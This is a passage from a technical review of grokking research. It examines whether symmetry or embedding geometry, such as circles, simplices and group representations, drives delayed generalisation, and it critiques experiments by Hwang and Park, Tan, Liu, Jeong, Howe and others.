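The circle has a higher loss because its neighbouring vectors are close together, but its norm is lower by 82.57. The sum of its loss and norm penalty is lower when 82.57λ exceeds the 0.236 difference in loss, so the critical λ is about 0.0029. With more classes, the difference in loss approaches a constant while the reduction in norm grows in proportion to the number of classes, so the critical λ falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number.

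The result depends on the choice of norm. Ordinary weight decay on a single matrix penalises the sum of its squared entries. That sum is 97 for both arrangements, since each has 97 vectors of length 1, so weight decay would not favour the circle. When the matrix is the product of two others, weight decay on both of them leads to a nuclear norm penalty on the product. A transformer has such pairs of matrices, but networks with a nonlinear step between two layers fit the assumption less well. The threshold of 0.0029 cannot be compared with the weight decay of 1 in Hwang and Park's runs, because AdamW shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the loss.

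Tan and colleagues also assume that every answer has equally many examples, and that the vector reaching the last layer points in the same direction as the right answer's vector. In their example, they set the temperature, which controls how confident the predictions are, to 1. The right answer then has a probability of only 2.2% on the circle and 2.8% in the simplex, compared with 1% for guessing. A network that has grokked is far more confident. Making the logits ten times larger raises the difference in loss to about 2.5 and the critical λ to about 0.03.

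The calculation also leaves out arrangements between one circle and the full simplex. With the same formula, five circles have a norm of √(2 × 5 × 97), or 31.1, and a loss only about 0.05 above the simplex's. At λ = 0.00286, the single circle and the simplex have the same penalised loss (the loss plus λ times the norm), about 0.28 above the simplex's loss alone. The penalised loss for five circles is lower, at about 0.14 above the simplex's loss alone. The account gives a good reason for a network to use fewer dimensions than a simplex, but it doesn't establish that a single circle is best.

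Tan and colleagues prove that, for vectors already in a plane, the loss is lowest when they are evenly spaced. The even spacing, which Proposition 7.1 doesn't establish, comes from the pressure to keep different answers apart. The proof doesn't use commutativity or associativity. But swapping the positions of two answers leaves this loss unchanged, so it can't explain why the answers follow the order of addition.

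That order has to come from the embeddings. Tan and colleagues argue that the last layer organises first and the embeddings follow. They assume that the vector reaching the last layer is roughly the sum of the two embeddings, but this can't be right when the embeddings form a single circle. With p = 5, their solution puts each input a at 144° × a and each answer c at 72° × c. For 0 + 1, the inputs are at 0° and 144°, and their sum points to 72°, the position of 1. For 0 + 2, the inputs are at 0° and 288°, and their sum points to 324°. The right answer is at 144°, in exactly the opposite direction, so it gets the lowest score. For p = 97, this happens with about half of the input pairs. The network's hidden layer must correct these cases, a step the simple sum leaves out.

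### Groups in which order matters

Rotations in a plane cannot represent a non-commutative group, because two such rotations give the same result in either order. The permutations of five objects form such a group, since swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the swaps in the opposite order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that networks use matrices instead. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of the group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a 2 × 2 rotation matrix and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b −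 c)/p), twice the score that a network computes from a circle.

For the group S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, the main representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Each matrix moves the five corners of a simplex in four-dimensional space in the same way as its permutation moves the objects. Its trace is the number of objects left in place, minus 1. If c is right, undoing it returns all five objects to their places and the score is 4. The highest-scoring wrong answers leave three objects in place and score 2.

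A 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries, so these embeddings need 16 dimensions. The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used 17 of a possible 120. The extra dimension held the sign of the permutation, which records whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Across random seeds and settings, networks used the same general method but varied considerably in which representations they learned. Networks trained on the same group had the same task and symmetries, so symmetry alone can't have determined which ones they learned.

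Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, work out how far symmetry narrows the choice of subspace. Renaming a as ga and b as bh changes the answer from ab to gabh. They prove that a subspace respects all such renamings only if it consists of complete blocks, one for each irreducible representation in some chosen set. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with blocks of 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions. Any selection of these blocks is allowed, so symmetry permits 128 subspaces, including the full 120-dimensional space that one-hot vectors occupy.

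The subspace must also distinguish all elements of the group, a property called faithfulness, and have as few dimensions as possible. The sign alone is not faithful, because it separates the permutations into only two classes. Exactly two subspaces, each with 16 dimensions, meet both conditions. For modular addition with a prime p, the same conditions select the cosine and sine of one frequency, which together form a single circle.

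In the 20 runs that Jeong and colleagues left to train normally, a median of 90.5% of the final embeddings' squared size lay in one of the two smallest subspaces, compared with 13.3% for random vectors. A network needs a faithful representation to solve the task, but it only tends to use one of the smallest. In eight of the runs the share was between 33% and 57%, and those networks also generalised fully.

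## Whether the geometry forms before or after the rise in test accuracy

Hwang and Park place geometric organisation last, after test accuracy is perfect. Other studies place it before the rise in test accuracy or at the same time.

In a footnote, Hwang and Park allow for some overlap, which narrows the disagreement. They add that in most cases the geometry becomes visible only once the effective dimension has fallen far enough. A circle could therefore be present, and in use, before anyone can see it in a plot.

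### How a complete circle can go unnoticed

Suppose a network has put its 113 symbols on a perfect circle that accounts for 20% of the variance in its embeddings, with 10% in each of the circle's two directions. The other 80% is left over from the random starting positions and from memorisation, and is spread over 40 more directions with 2% in each. The later layers use only the circle, so every answer is right. But all 42 directions pass the 1% cut-off, so the effective dimension is 42.

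The leftover part no longer helps to reduce the loss, so weight decay shrinks it, while the training loss keeps the circle at its size. At the common settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1), the numbers develop like this:

| Steps after the circle is complete | Circle's share of the variance | Share of each leftover component | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% | 42 |
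| 500 | 40% | 1.5% | 42 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 0.9% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 93% | 0.2% | 2 |

The effective dimension drops about 900 steps after the network has completed its circle and begun to answer perfectly. Dating the geometry by this curve would therefore put it after generalisation, although the circle came first. In a real network, the leftover components would differ in size and pass the cut-off one by one, so the drop would be more gradual.

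A plot of the two leading components would show this circle from the start, because its components hold 10% each and the leftover ones hold only 2% each. But Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If five circles shared the same 20%, each of their ten components would also hold 2%, and the leading components would mix the circles with the leftover part. The circles would then appear in a plot only after the leftover part had shrunk, as the footnote describes.

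A falling effective dimension therefore shows when the embeddings become compressed, which may be well after the circle forms. A more direct way to find when the circle forms would be to take the frequencies from the finished network and measure how much of the embeddings' variance lies along them at each earlier checkpoint.

### Parallelograms and unseen answers

Another argument is that the geometry has to form first, because it makes unseen answers correct. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues developed this argument in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), using a deliberately simple network. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. The main task is ordinary addition without wrapping round, so 6 + 8 is 14.

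Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with 5 at (2, 1), 9 at (6, 3), 6 at (3, 3) and 8 at (5, 1). The embeddings of 6 and 8 add up to (8, 4), and so do those of 5 and 9. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with 5 opposite 9 and 6 opposite 8. If the decoder has learned from the training example 6 + 8 to output 14 for (8, 4), it will also answer 5 + 9 correctly, even if that pair was never in the training set, because it receives the same vector.

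Liu and colleagues turn this into a score, the representation quality index. Under correct addition, two different pairs with the same sum can form a parallelogram. The index is the share of these possible parallelograms that the embeddings contain, within a small tolerance. Embeddings evenly spaced along a straight line score 1, and random embeddings almost always score 0.

A network can reach high accuracy without a high score. In one of their illustrations, a network with a score of 0.6 gets 90% of its unseen pairs right, because an unseen pair needs to coincide with only one training pair. With the numbers 0 to 9, five pairs add up to 9, which allows ten parallelograms. If the training set contains four of those pairs, one parallelogram linking the fifth to any of them is enough for the network to answer correctly. In this model, a network with a partly formed geometry can generalise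 well, and the remaining parallelograms may form later.

The embeddings get their shape from the training examples. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder has to output 14 for both. A decoder that never gives the same output for two different inputs can do this only if the two pairs of embeddings have the same sum, so fitting the training set forces the four embeddings into a parallelogram. Parallelograms from different training examples together fix the positions of all the symbols, which determines the unseen answers. The network's answers respect the symmetry because its embeddings have the right shape, which reverses Hwang and Park's order of cause and effect.

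This conclusion relies on the decoder's limits. A flexible decoder can learn to output 14 at two separate points, so two pairs can get the same answer without forming a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their modular addition example the decoder divides the plane into slices, like a pizza, and gives every point in a slice the same answer. The model also adds the two embeddings before decoding, which makes it commutative from the start, so it can't be used to study when a network learns commutativity.

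To predict how long the process takes, Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with a simpler one. For every two training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) with the same sum, they take the squared gap

|E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²,

where E_i is the embedding of i. They average the gaps and divide by the total squared size of the embeddings, so that the embeddings can't lower the loss just by shrinking. Under gradient descent, each departure from the straight line then decays exponentially at its own rate, and the slowest one determines how long the line takes to form. If the training set has too few pairs with equal sums, the slowest rate is zero and the line never forms. For the numbers 0 to 9, they calculate that this usually happens when the training set holds less than about 40% of the pairs. Real networks showed a threshold at about the same place, and above it they organised faster when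 they had more data.

These experiments are weak evidence about whether the geometry or the rise in test accuracy came first. When Liu and colleagues compare speeds, they define the grokking step as the step at which the quality index passes 0.95, so the geometry and the grokking coincide by definition. Their predictions of accuracy from the embeddings agree well with the measured values, but they compare runs with different training fractions, not different moments in one run. They also show a transformer's embeddings for modular addition at three points in training. At step 1,000 the network had memorised the training pairs and got 10% of the unseen pairs right, and at step 20,000 it got all of them right and its embeddings were organised. Either change could have come first in the 19,000 steps between.

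Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) state a similar finding in the title of their workshop paper, *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*. "Match" implies that the two changes happen together, so the title does not establish which comes first. Hwang and Park cite the paper, along with Liu and colleagues, for the view that a sharp reorganisation of the geometry is the main signal of generalisation.

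### Output weights first

Tan and colleagues claim that the last layer's output weights form a circle first, the embeddings follow, and the network generalises only after that. Their evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

They prove that output weights in a plane would hold the embeddings to that plane. Let h be the vector that reaches the last layer, w_c the output vector for answer c, and P(c) the network's probability for it. Training pushes h in the direction

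w_right − Σ P(c)·w_c,

where w_right is the vector for the right answer. This is a combination of output vectors, so if all of those lie in one plane, the push does too. If h is also a fixed linear function of the sum of the two embeddings, every push on an embedding lies in a single plane as well. The rest of the embedding gets no support from the training loss, and weight decay removes it.

The proof relies heavily on two assumptions. It assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, so it doesn't show that they get there before the embeddings do. It also assumes that the network applies the same linear function to every input pair. But the paper's network uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so different pairs activate different neurons and the function changes from pair to pair. Training can then push an embedding in many directions even if the output weights lie in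 a plane.

Tan and colleagues' only measurement is of a trained network for p = 97, whose embeddings and output weights both lie on circles. It doesn't show which circle formed first. For the order, they rely on earlier work, including Liu and colleagues' finding that a network memorises when its decoder learns quickly and its embeddings learn slowly. No proof or measurement supports the last step, that the network generalises only once it has learned the embeddings, and none of their theorems involve test accuracy.

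### Loops in the embeddings

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, tracked the shape of the embeddings through training without assuming a particular frequency. They used persistent homology, a method for finding clusters and loops in a set of points. It links any two points closer together than a distance ε. As ε increases from zero, clusters merge, and a loop may appear and later fill in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the values of ε at which it appears and fills in. For 113 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears when neighbours link up, at 0.06, and fills in at about 1.74, so its persistence is about 1.7. Loops among random points usually fill in soon after they appear.

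Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and fully connected networks on addition for p = 113, 149 and 197, with 20, 25 or 30% of the table as training data and five seeds per setting. They saved each network every 500 steps. For p = 197, the transformers generalised around steps 15,000 to 20,000 with 30% of the table, and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 with 20%. The persistence of the most prominent loop in the embeddings stayed between 0.075 and 0.08 while the network was only memorising, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25. This rise followed the grokking step, coming earlier with more training data. They report the same alignment for the two smaller primes at all three training fractions.

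They also shuffled part of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformers still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, the networks memorised but did not generalise within 60,000 steps. The correlation between loop persistence and test accuracy also nearly vanished, so training for a long time doesn't produce the loop by itself.

Tang and colleagues compared changes in test accuracy between checkpoints with changes in the shape of the embeddings. In transformers, the two series matched best at a lag of about 1,000 steps, with accuracy changing first. They conclude that the network learns a correct way to answer and reorganises its embeddings afterwards. Their conclusion agrees with Hwang and Park. In the fully connected networks there was almost no lag.

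A lag of 1,000 steps is only two checkpoints, and the comparison shows when the two series change together most closely, not when either starts to change. The choice of quantity also matters. For transformers, Tang and colleagues plot the lag for the total persistence of clusters, which is the combined length of the shortest set of links that joins all the points. Leftover variance strongly affects this total because it keeps neighbouring symbols apart.

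The circle in the table above shows how strong this effect can be. If the leftover part adds the same amount to every squared distance, and the embeddings are rescaled to a constant overall size, then over the 2,000 steps the total length of the links falls from about 140 to 40 and the persistence of the loop rises from 0.2 to 1.3. For the circle alone, the total length would be only 6. Both measures would therefore change as if the embeddings had undergone a large reorganisation, although the circle itself stayed the same. With Tang and colleagues' settings, weight decay is about a third as fast as in the table, so this process would take about 6,000 steps. The measured lag is therefore compatible with a circle that was already complete when test accuracy rose.

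Loop persistence can also miss circles altogether. When a network uses every frequency equally, the symbols form a simplex. They all link up at the same value of ε, so no loop appears.

### Half-formed geometry at the grokking step

Jeong and colleagues avoid some of these problems by calculating before training which subspace the embeddings should move towards. They train networks to combine permutations of five objects, using 40% of the table, and track how well the embeddings align with this subspace. They measure alignment as the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the subspace, which is 0.133 for random embeddings.

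Twenty ordinary runs memorised by step 400 and reached 95% test accuracy at a median of 64,050 steps. The median alignment was 0.545 at the first measurement after that point and 0.905 by the end of training. Just over half of the total increase had therefore happened by the time the networks generalised. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a network generalises once it is close enough to the target, before reaching it. In these runs, the first clear signs of geometry appeared before generalisation but the geometry settled afterwards, so the order depends on which of these counts as forming.

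The accuracy threshold also matters. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues confined new networks to the 16 leading principal components of a finished network. The new networks passed 95% test accuracy within 9,500 steps but then stalled at about 97%. With 26 components, they reached at least 99.95%. Directions that hold little of the variance can thus be necessary for the last few per cent of accuracy. This matters for claims about perfect accuracy and is a reason not to dismiss everything outside the leading components.

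The networks in these runs had orderly structure for much of the plateau, but it was mostly not the kind that eventually solved the task. Jeong and colleagues split each network's output into an orderly part, which follows the group's representations, and a remainder, which holds the memorised answers. At step 10,000, 96% of the orderly part came from the sign representation, which only separates even permutations from odd ones. The representation that eventually solved the task grew about 60-fold between the middle of the delay and the grokking step, but overtook the sign representation only at the end.

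The sign can't solve the task because it leaves 60 possible answers for every question. Jeong and colleagues generalise this into a ceiling on accuracy. Addition on a twelve-hour clock is a simpler example. A circle with frequency 3 places each symbol 90° past the previous one, so 0, 4 and 8 land on the same point. A network that receives only this circle can't distinguish those three, no matter how many layers follow or how long it trains. It can work out the remainder of a + b after division by 4. That leaves three possible answers, so it can't get more than a third of the table right. In general, the ceiling for such tasks is 1 divided by the number of symbols that share a point.

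They tested the ceiling in 163 configurations covering four tasks and 17 groups. In the 157 where some symbols merged, accuracy settled within 3% of the calculated level on average. This is strong evidence that a network needs embeddings that keep the symbols apart, but it doesn't show whether the geometry forms before or after test accuracy rises. The ceiling applies only when an experimenter removes the useful directions completely. An untrained network's random embeddings already keep all symbols apart, so the ceiling doesn't prevent a network from generalising before its embeddings have any visible shape.

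### Geometry in place before generalisation

If a network lacked only the right geometry, imposing it should produce generalisation almost at once. Jeong and colleagues found that this happens when the network has not yet memorised anything. Networks confined to the target subspace from the start reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 150 steps, before they had fitted their training sets.

The effect was much smaller in networks that had already memorised. At step 5,000, Jeong and colleagues paused twenty ordinary runs, rotated the embeddings to an alignment of 0.7 and let training continue. The networks grokked 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation towards a random subspace, so the direction of the rotation mattered. But a typical run would still not have grokked until about step 27,000, even though its alignment had been raised above the level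 most ordinary runs have when they grok. By contrast, the formula that Jeong and colleagues fitted to runs with rotated starting embeddings gives about 800 steps for a network that begins at 0.7.

These networks had well-aligned embeddings for some 20,000 steps while still failing on most of the test set, unless further training partly undid the rotation. The obvious difference from a fresh start is that the later layers had already adapted to the memorised solution. Embeddings can therefore be well aligned long before the network generalises, and finding a circle in them doesn't establish that the network is using it.

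Geometry can even appear when there is nothing to generalise to. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained eight-layer transformers to name a node that follows a given node in a graph. The training data covered all 60 nodes, so the networks only had to memorise, and they did so almost perfectly. Reddy and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the networks' final-layer vectors:

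| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| **One-way chain** | 0.04 |
| **One-way cycle** | 0.04 |
| **Random graph with three links per node** | 0.33 |
| **Ring with some links rewired at random** | 0.63 |

On the rewired ring, where each node starts with links to its four nearest neighbours, memorisation alone produced vectors that partly reflect the layout of the graph. On the chain it produced no such order, though a straight line would have scored 1. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to how interchangeable the nodes are. In a chain or cycle, every node plays the same role in the task, so many arrangements of the vectors work equally well. Shared neighbours may also contribute. Nearby nodes on the rewired ring often link to the same nodes, which favours similar vectors, while no two nodes in a one-way chain have the same successor.

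The score for the cycle is less informative. On a one-way cycle of 60 nodes, it takes one step to get from node 3 to node 4 and 59 to get back, but the distance between their vectors is the same in both directions. If the correlation includes both directions, even a perfect ring scores zero. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-way links, and the cycle still scored well below the rewired ring. Even with two-way links, a rank correlation would miss some circles. With p = 5 and a frequency of 2, the symbols 0 and 1 are further apart than 0 and 2, so a perfect circle for addition would have a correlation of −1 with the ordinary order of the numbers.

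Hwang and Park's networks did arrange the embeddings of a 64-node graph in a ring, but their task was to find the distance between any two nodes, which depends on the layout of the whole graph, while naming the next node does not. Whether a network needs a geometry at all therefore depends partly on the task. Reddy and colleagues examined only fully trained networks, so their results don't show when the geometry appeared.

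### Which layer holds the circle

Most of these measurements use the embeddings, but a network can also store a circle in its other weights. Hwang and Park represent each of their 113 symbols with 128 numbers. With random starting values, the 113 vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a single matrix can move them to any positions, including evenly spaced points on a circle. The next layer's weights could be that matrix. The network would then compute with a circle while its embeddings still looked random, and the circle might become visible in the embeddings only after thousands of steps of weight decay. The networks studied by He and colleagues, which have no separate embeddings, store their cosines in the neurons' weights in this way.

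The evidence that geometry comes late is therefore mostly evidence that the embeddings become compressed late. That part of Hwang and Park's order is plausible, and Jeong and colleagues' figures support it, since alignment kept rising long after the networks had generalised. But the circle itself may form earlier. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss began to fall during the plateau, so the part of the output based on circles was already improving while test accuracy was low.

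An experiment on saved checkpoints could decide between the two readings. The experimenter would take the frequencies from the finished network, remove everything else from the input to the first layer after the embeddings, and measure test accuracy at each checkpoint. If accuracy on the circles alone is already high when the symmetry violation begins to fall, the geometry came first and Hwang and Park have the order wrong. If it stays low until after the full network has reached 100%, the network first generalised by some other means and the circle belongs to a later stage.

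## Experiments that push a network towards symmetry or low dimension

To test the claim about cause, Hwang and Park add a term to the quantity that training minimises, which becomes

L_CE + α‖θ‖² + λ·L_aux.

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy on the training examples, θ stands for all the weights, α sets the strength of weight decay, and L_aux penalises either symmetry violation or an unwanted geometry. The experiments use λ = 1. If acquiring the symmetries makes a network generalise, a network penalised for violating them should reach 100% test accuracy sooner.

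Hwang and Park use the same quantities as symmetry losses and as measures of symmetry violation. For the modular operations, they try the commutativity and associativity losses separately and together.

Three geometry penalties do not refer to any symmetry. A penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) favours embeddings with few dimensions, an entropy penalty discourages diffuse embeddings, and a Lipschitz penalty favours representations that change smoothly from one point to the next.

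Hwang and Park's comparison also includes GrokFast, a change to the training algorithm that doesn't rely on any knowledge of the task. It amplifies slow trends in the gradient by keeping a running average of past gradients and adding a multiple of that average to each new one. With a common setting (a decay factor of 0.98 and a multiple of 2), a constant component of the gradient becomes three times as large, while one that flips sign at every step changes by only about 2%.

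On addition, the 7 × 7 lattice and comparisons by two attributes, networks reached perfect test accuracy soonest with the symmetry losses. The geometry penalties helped less, and GrokFast sped up learning on some tasks but slowed it on others. Hwang and Park plot the step counts for all fourteen tasks but quantify only one speed-up, of up to two orders of magnitude in runs without weight decay. The combined loss also helped on addition when they varied the initial size of the embeddings or multiplied the network's output by a constant, two changes that can themselves create or lengthen the delay before test accuracy rises.

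The ranking of symmetry above geometry depends on giving every penalty the same weight, λ = 1. The nuclear norm of 97 unit vectors on a circle is 13.9, about three times the cross-entropy of random guessing (ln 97, or 4.6). Unless Hwang and Park rescaled it, the nuclear-norm penalty could dominate training, and a weaker one might work better. A fair comparison would use the best weight for each penalty.

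### How much the symmetry losses reveal about the test answers

If the training set contains 3 + 8 but not 8 + 3, the commutativity loss in effect supplies a test answer, because a network that has learned to answer 11 to 3 + 8 can only bring the loss to zero by answering 11 to 8 + 3 as well. Applying the loss to the swaps of all training pairs would raise the known share of the table from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7²).

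Hwang and Park don't specify whether the inputs to their losses for modular arithmetic come only from the training set. This matters even more for associativity, because comparing (a + b, c) with (a, b + c) using true inner sums requires knowing both sums. If the triples come from the whole table, a training set with 30% of the table contains both sums for only 9% of them (0.3²), and the rest require at least one withheld answer. Minimising this loss over the whole table is therefore close to training on the test set. Using the network's own inner sums would avoid the withheld answers, though associativity would still constrain the test predictions.

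In the graph tasks, the training set contains 80% of the distances. Two nodes that are ten apart on the ring have nine nodes between them. For each of the nine, there is a 64% chance that both shorter distances are in the training set, in which case the triangle equality gives the longer one. The chance that none of the nine gives it is about 1 in 10,000. The transitivity loss gives less information about test answers, because reversing all three answers in a triple leaves the loss unchanged. It determines a test answer only when the network already gets the other two right, and at a training fraction of 0.2, both are training examples for just 4% of triples.

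If adding a symmetry loss makes a network generalise sooner, that shows the symmetry is useful information, but it doesn't show that networks trained without that loss generalise by acquiring the symmetry. Adding the test pairs to the training set would also make the network reach perfect test accuracy sooner, even though networks don't normally generalise by training on test pairs.

The speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude comes from a setting in which the losses may reveal many of the test answers. The runs without weight decay, which generalised even without these losses, used a two-layer fully connected network and 80% of the addition table, so they differ from the main experiments in weight decay, architecture and training fraction. With 80% of the table, the training pairs and their swaps together cover all but 4% of it, so a commutativity loss on those swaps would nearly solve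 the task on its own.

Measuring the time to perfect accuracy may also exaggerate the ratio, since a network without weight decay may take a very long time to get its last few cells right. The time to 95% accuracy would show whether the symmetry losses speed up the main rise or mostly the final corrections.

### Teaching commutativity with swapped pairs

In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang added a penalty to the loss, with p = 113, of 100 times the mean squared difference between the logits for a + b and b + a on the training samples. The network generalised sooner than with ordinary training or with their noisy embeddings. They infer that the noise worked because it taught the network commutativity.

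They don't specify whether b + a must also be a training pair. If it need not be, the loss supplies answers to mirror pairs as before. If it must be, the loss supplies no new answers, but it can still change training a good deal. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 for one order and 14 for the other, and all other logits are 0. Both predictions are more than 99% confident, and their KL divergence is only about 0.01, but the penalty is 14. The network can reduce the penalty by making the two orders agree or by shrinking all its logits. Since growing logits are one known obstacle to generalisation, some of the speed-up may be unrelated to commutativity.

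Park and colleagues left the loss alone and added the swap of every pair to the training batch, with its answer. They trained two-block transformers on commutative operations mod 97 and counted a run as grokked if it passed 99% within 100,000 steps. Some of their results, in steps:

| Operation | Training examples | Ordinary training | With swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x + y** | 5,000 | 27,167 | 10,171 |
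| **x + y** | 4,000 | 15,359 | 31,699 |
| **x × y** | 5,000 | 32,839 | 7,419 |
| **x × y** | 4,000 | did not grok | 31,419 |
| **x² + y² + x + y** | 6,000 | 584 | 714 |
| **x² + y² + x + y** | 5,000 | 3,374 | 1,014 |
| **x² + y² + xy** | 9,000 | 1,859 | 2,989 |

Across the fifteen combinations of operation and training size, the swapped pairs made grokking faster in six and slower in three. In two others, the networks grokked only with the swapped pairs, and in the remaining four they didn't grok with or without them.

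The individual figures are unreliable. For addition with 5,000 examples, the ordinary runs have a spread of 28,853 steps around their average of 27,167. With 4,000 examples the reported spread is zero, which suggests that each method was run only once, so the apparent slowdown could be chance. Still, the augmentation roughly halved the number of unknown cells in the table, and an effect as large as Hwang and Park's should be visible despite the noise.

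In the failed runs with 3,000 examples, the final accuracy for addition was 33.5% without the swapped pairs and 53.1% with them. The 3,000 examples fill 32% of the table, or 54% with their swaps. If Park and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole table, the accuracies are close to what memorisation alone would produce. On that reading, the network memorised the extra cells but learned nothing further about addition.

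### The same loss with true, related and random groupings

None of these experiments tests whether a loss of the same form would help if it carried the wrong information. Howe (2026) ran that control in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for p = 97 and sorted the training pairs into groups. A contrastive loss pulled together the last layer's input vectors for pairs in the same group and pushed vectors from different groups apart.

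Grouping by a + b uses only the training answers, which the network already has. A second grouping used a − b, and a third was random, with groups of the same sizes. In a follow-up, Howe added two more. One grouped pairs by the approximate size of both numbers, so 23 + 41 went with 28 + 45. The other grouped only (a, b) with (b, a).

| Grouping | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median effect on speed |
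|---|---|---|
| **None (ordinary training)** | 10 of 10 | – |
| **Same a + b** | 22 of 30 | 20% less time at the highest strength, about 20% more at the two lower ones |
| **Same a − b** | 14 of 15 | 25% more time |
| **Random** | 0 of 20 | – |
| **Similar sizes** | 1 of 15 | – |
| **Swapped pairs only** | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |

The choice of grouping clearly matters, since the same loss can allow or prevent generalisation depending on the grouping. But the true grouping didn't reliably speed up generalisation. In its best run, the network generalised at epoch 2,000, compared with epoch 5,500 for ordinary training from the same random start, while in eight of its thirty runs the network didn't generalise within the time allowed.

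The result for a − b is hard to reconcile with a simple symmetry account. When a and b are unequal, a − b and b − a are different numbers mod 97, so this loss pushes the vectors for (a, b) and (b, a) apart and works against commutativity inside the network. Even so, 14 of the 15 networks learned addition. Howe's explanation is that addition and subtraction use the same cosines and sines of each input and differ only in how they combine them. A network can store both results in one vector and use only the sum for its answer. On this view, the loss must not require features that are useless for addition, as the random and similar-size groupings do.

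The experiment with swapped pairs is the best evidence that a symmetry can speed up generalisation by itself. It reveals no test answers, because both members of each pair come from the training set. But the control is incomplete. It randomly groups each pair with about 28 others, whereas a swapped pair has one partner, so the control network had far more arbitrary structure to memorise. A closer test would match the same number of training pairs with random partners. It would also show how much of the benefit comes from pushing unrelated pairs apart, which the loss does however the partners are chosen.

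The a + b loss helped most when applied early in training. When Howe applied it at its highest strength for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave 2.1 times the ordinary speed. Leaving it on throughout gave only 1.25 times, and two runs failed to generalise. The loss roughly doubles or triples the overall size of the weights, and Howe thinks this growth eventually cancels the benefit.

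### Speed-ups from smaller weights and fewer dimensions

Howe tested that explanation by rescaling the weights at every step to keep their overall size at 45, slightly below where they settle in ordinary training. With the a + b loss and this limit, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. In the follow-up, Howe found that, at the best setting, a network with the limit but no extra loss generalised as early as one with the true grouping.

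A network can therefore generalise early without any help with symmetry. The grouping loss helped when the limit was badly chosen. Each increase of 10 in the permitted size slowed ordinary training by a factor of about 31, but training with the grouping loss by only 1.22. These estimates come from three runs per setting.

GrokFast helped less in the same system. All five runs generalised, typically in 77% of the time ordinary training took from the same random start. Limiting the weights is also a task-independent method, so Hwang and Park's mixed results for GrokFast don't mean that such methods are always weak.

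Direct pressure towards low dimension can work much better than it did in Hwang and Park's comparison. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) trained fully connected networks on 30% of the addition table, with a penalty on the total variance of each hidden layer's activations outside their leading principal components. Ordinary networks took 362,000 steps on average to grok, while networks with a well-chosen penalty took about 7,000, some 52 times fewer. A very weak penalty had little effect, and a very strong one could prevent grokking. Starting the penalty between steps 2,000 and 4,000 worked best, while starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave slower and more variable results.

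The factor of 52 can't be compared with Hwang and Park's speed-ups, because the network, the layers being pushed and the tuning all differ. But it undermines the conclusion that geometry only stabilises a solution that symmetry has already produced.

It is less certain that low dimension was responsible. Kazanskii's penalty also falls if the network shrinks its activations, so it may act partly like a limit on their size. The best average result came from allowing 64 components, the mildest compression tested, while allowing eight or fewer was slower and less reliable. A large early drop in dimension was not enough for grokking in ordinary runs, where the effective dimension of the deepest hidden layer had halved by about step 15,000 to 25,000 but grokking came only at step 250,000 to 500,000.

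*The Geometric Origin of Grokking* (ICML 2026) introduces R2G (Repel-to-Grokking), which adds a loss that pushes apart the vectors for different symbols. On mathematical and language tasks, it made networks more likely to generalise, including in some runs that would otherwise have failed. The paper attributes the effect to changes in the angles between the vectors.

Evenly spaced points on a circle satisfy both repulsion and compression, because they occupy only two dimensions and are far apart for points in a plane. Repulsion alone would favour a simplex, where all points are equally far apart, so the order of the symbols must come from the training examples. R2G's success supports a causal role for geometry, but it doesn't show that a low-dimensional shape has to come first.

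### Architectures that match the task

An experimenter can also build a constraint into the network before training. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried two constraints on one-layer transformers with p = 113 and a training fraction of 0.3. The first keeps the network's internal vectors on a sphere by rescaling them to length 1 after every operation. It also rescales the output vectors, which limits the logits to between −10 and 10. The second replaces the learned attention weights, which set how much each input contributes, with equal weights for a, b and the equals sign.

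On addition, the spherical constraint cut the average time to generalise from about 54,000 epochs to 2,400, and training and test accuracy rose together. Keeping only the trained networks' five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of their accuracy, which shows that they used the familiar circles. The benefit was smaller at a learning rate six times higher, where ordinary networks needed 7,800 epochs and spherical ones needed 1,560, or 820 without weight decay. On multiplication, the constraint cut the time to 95% test accuracy from about 28,000 epochs to 2,300.

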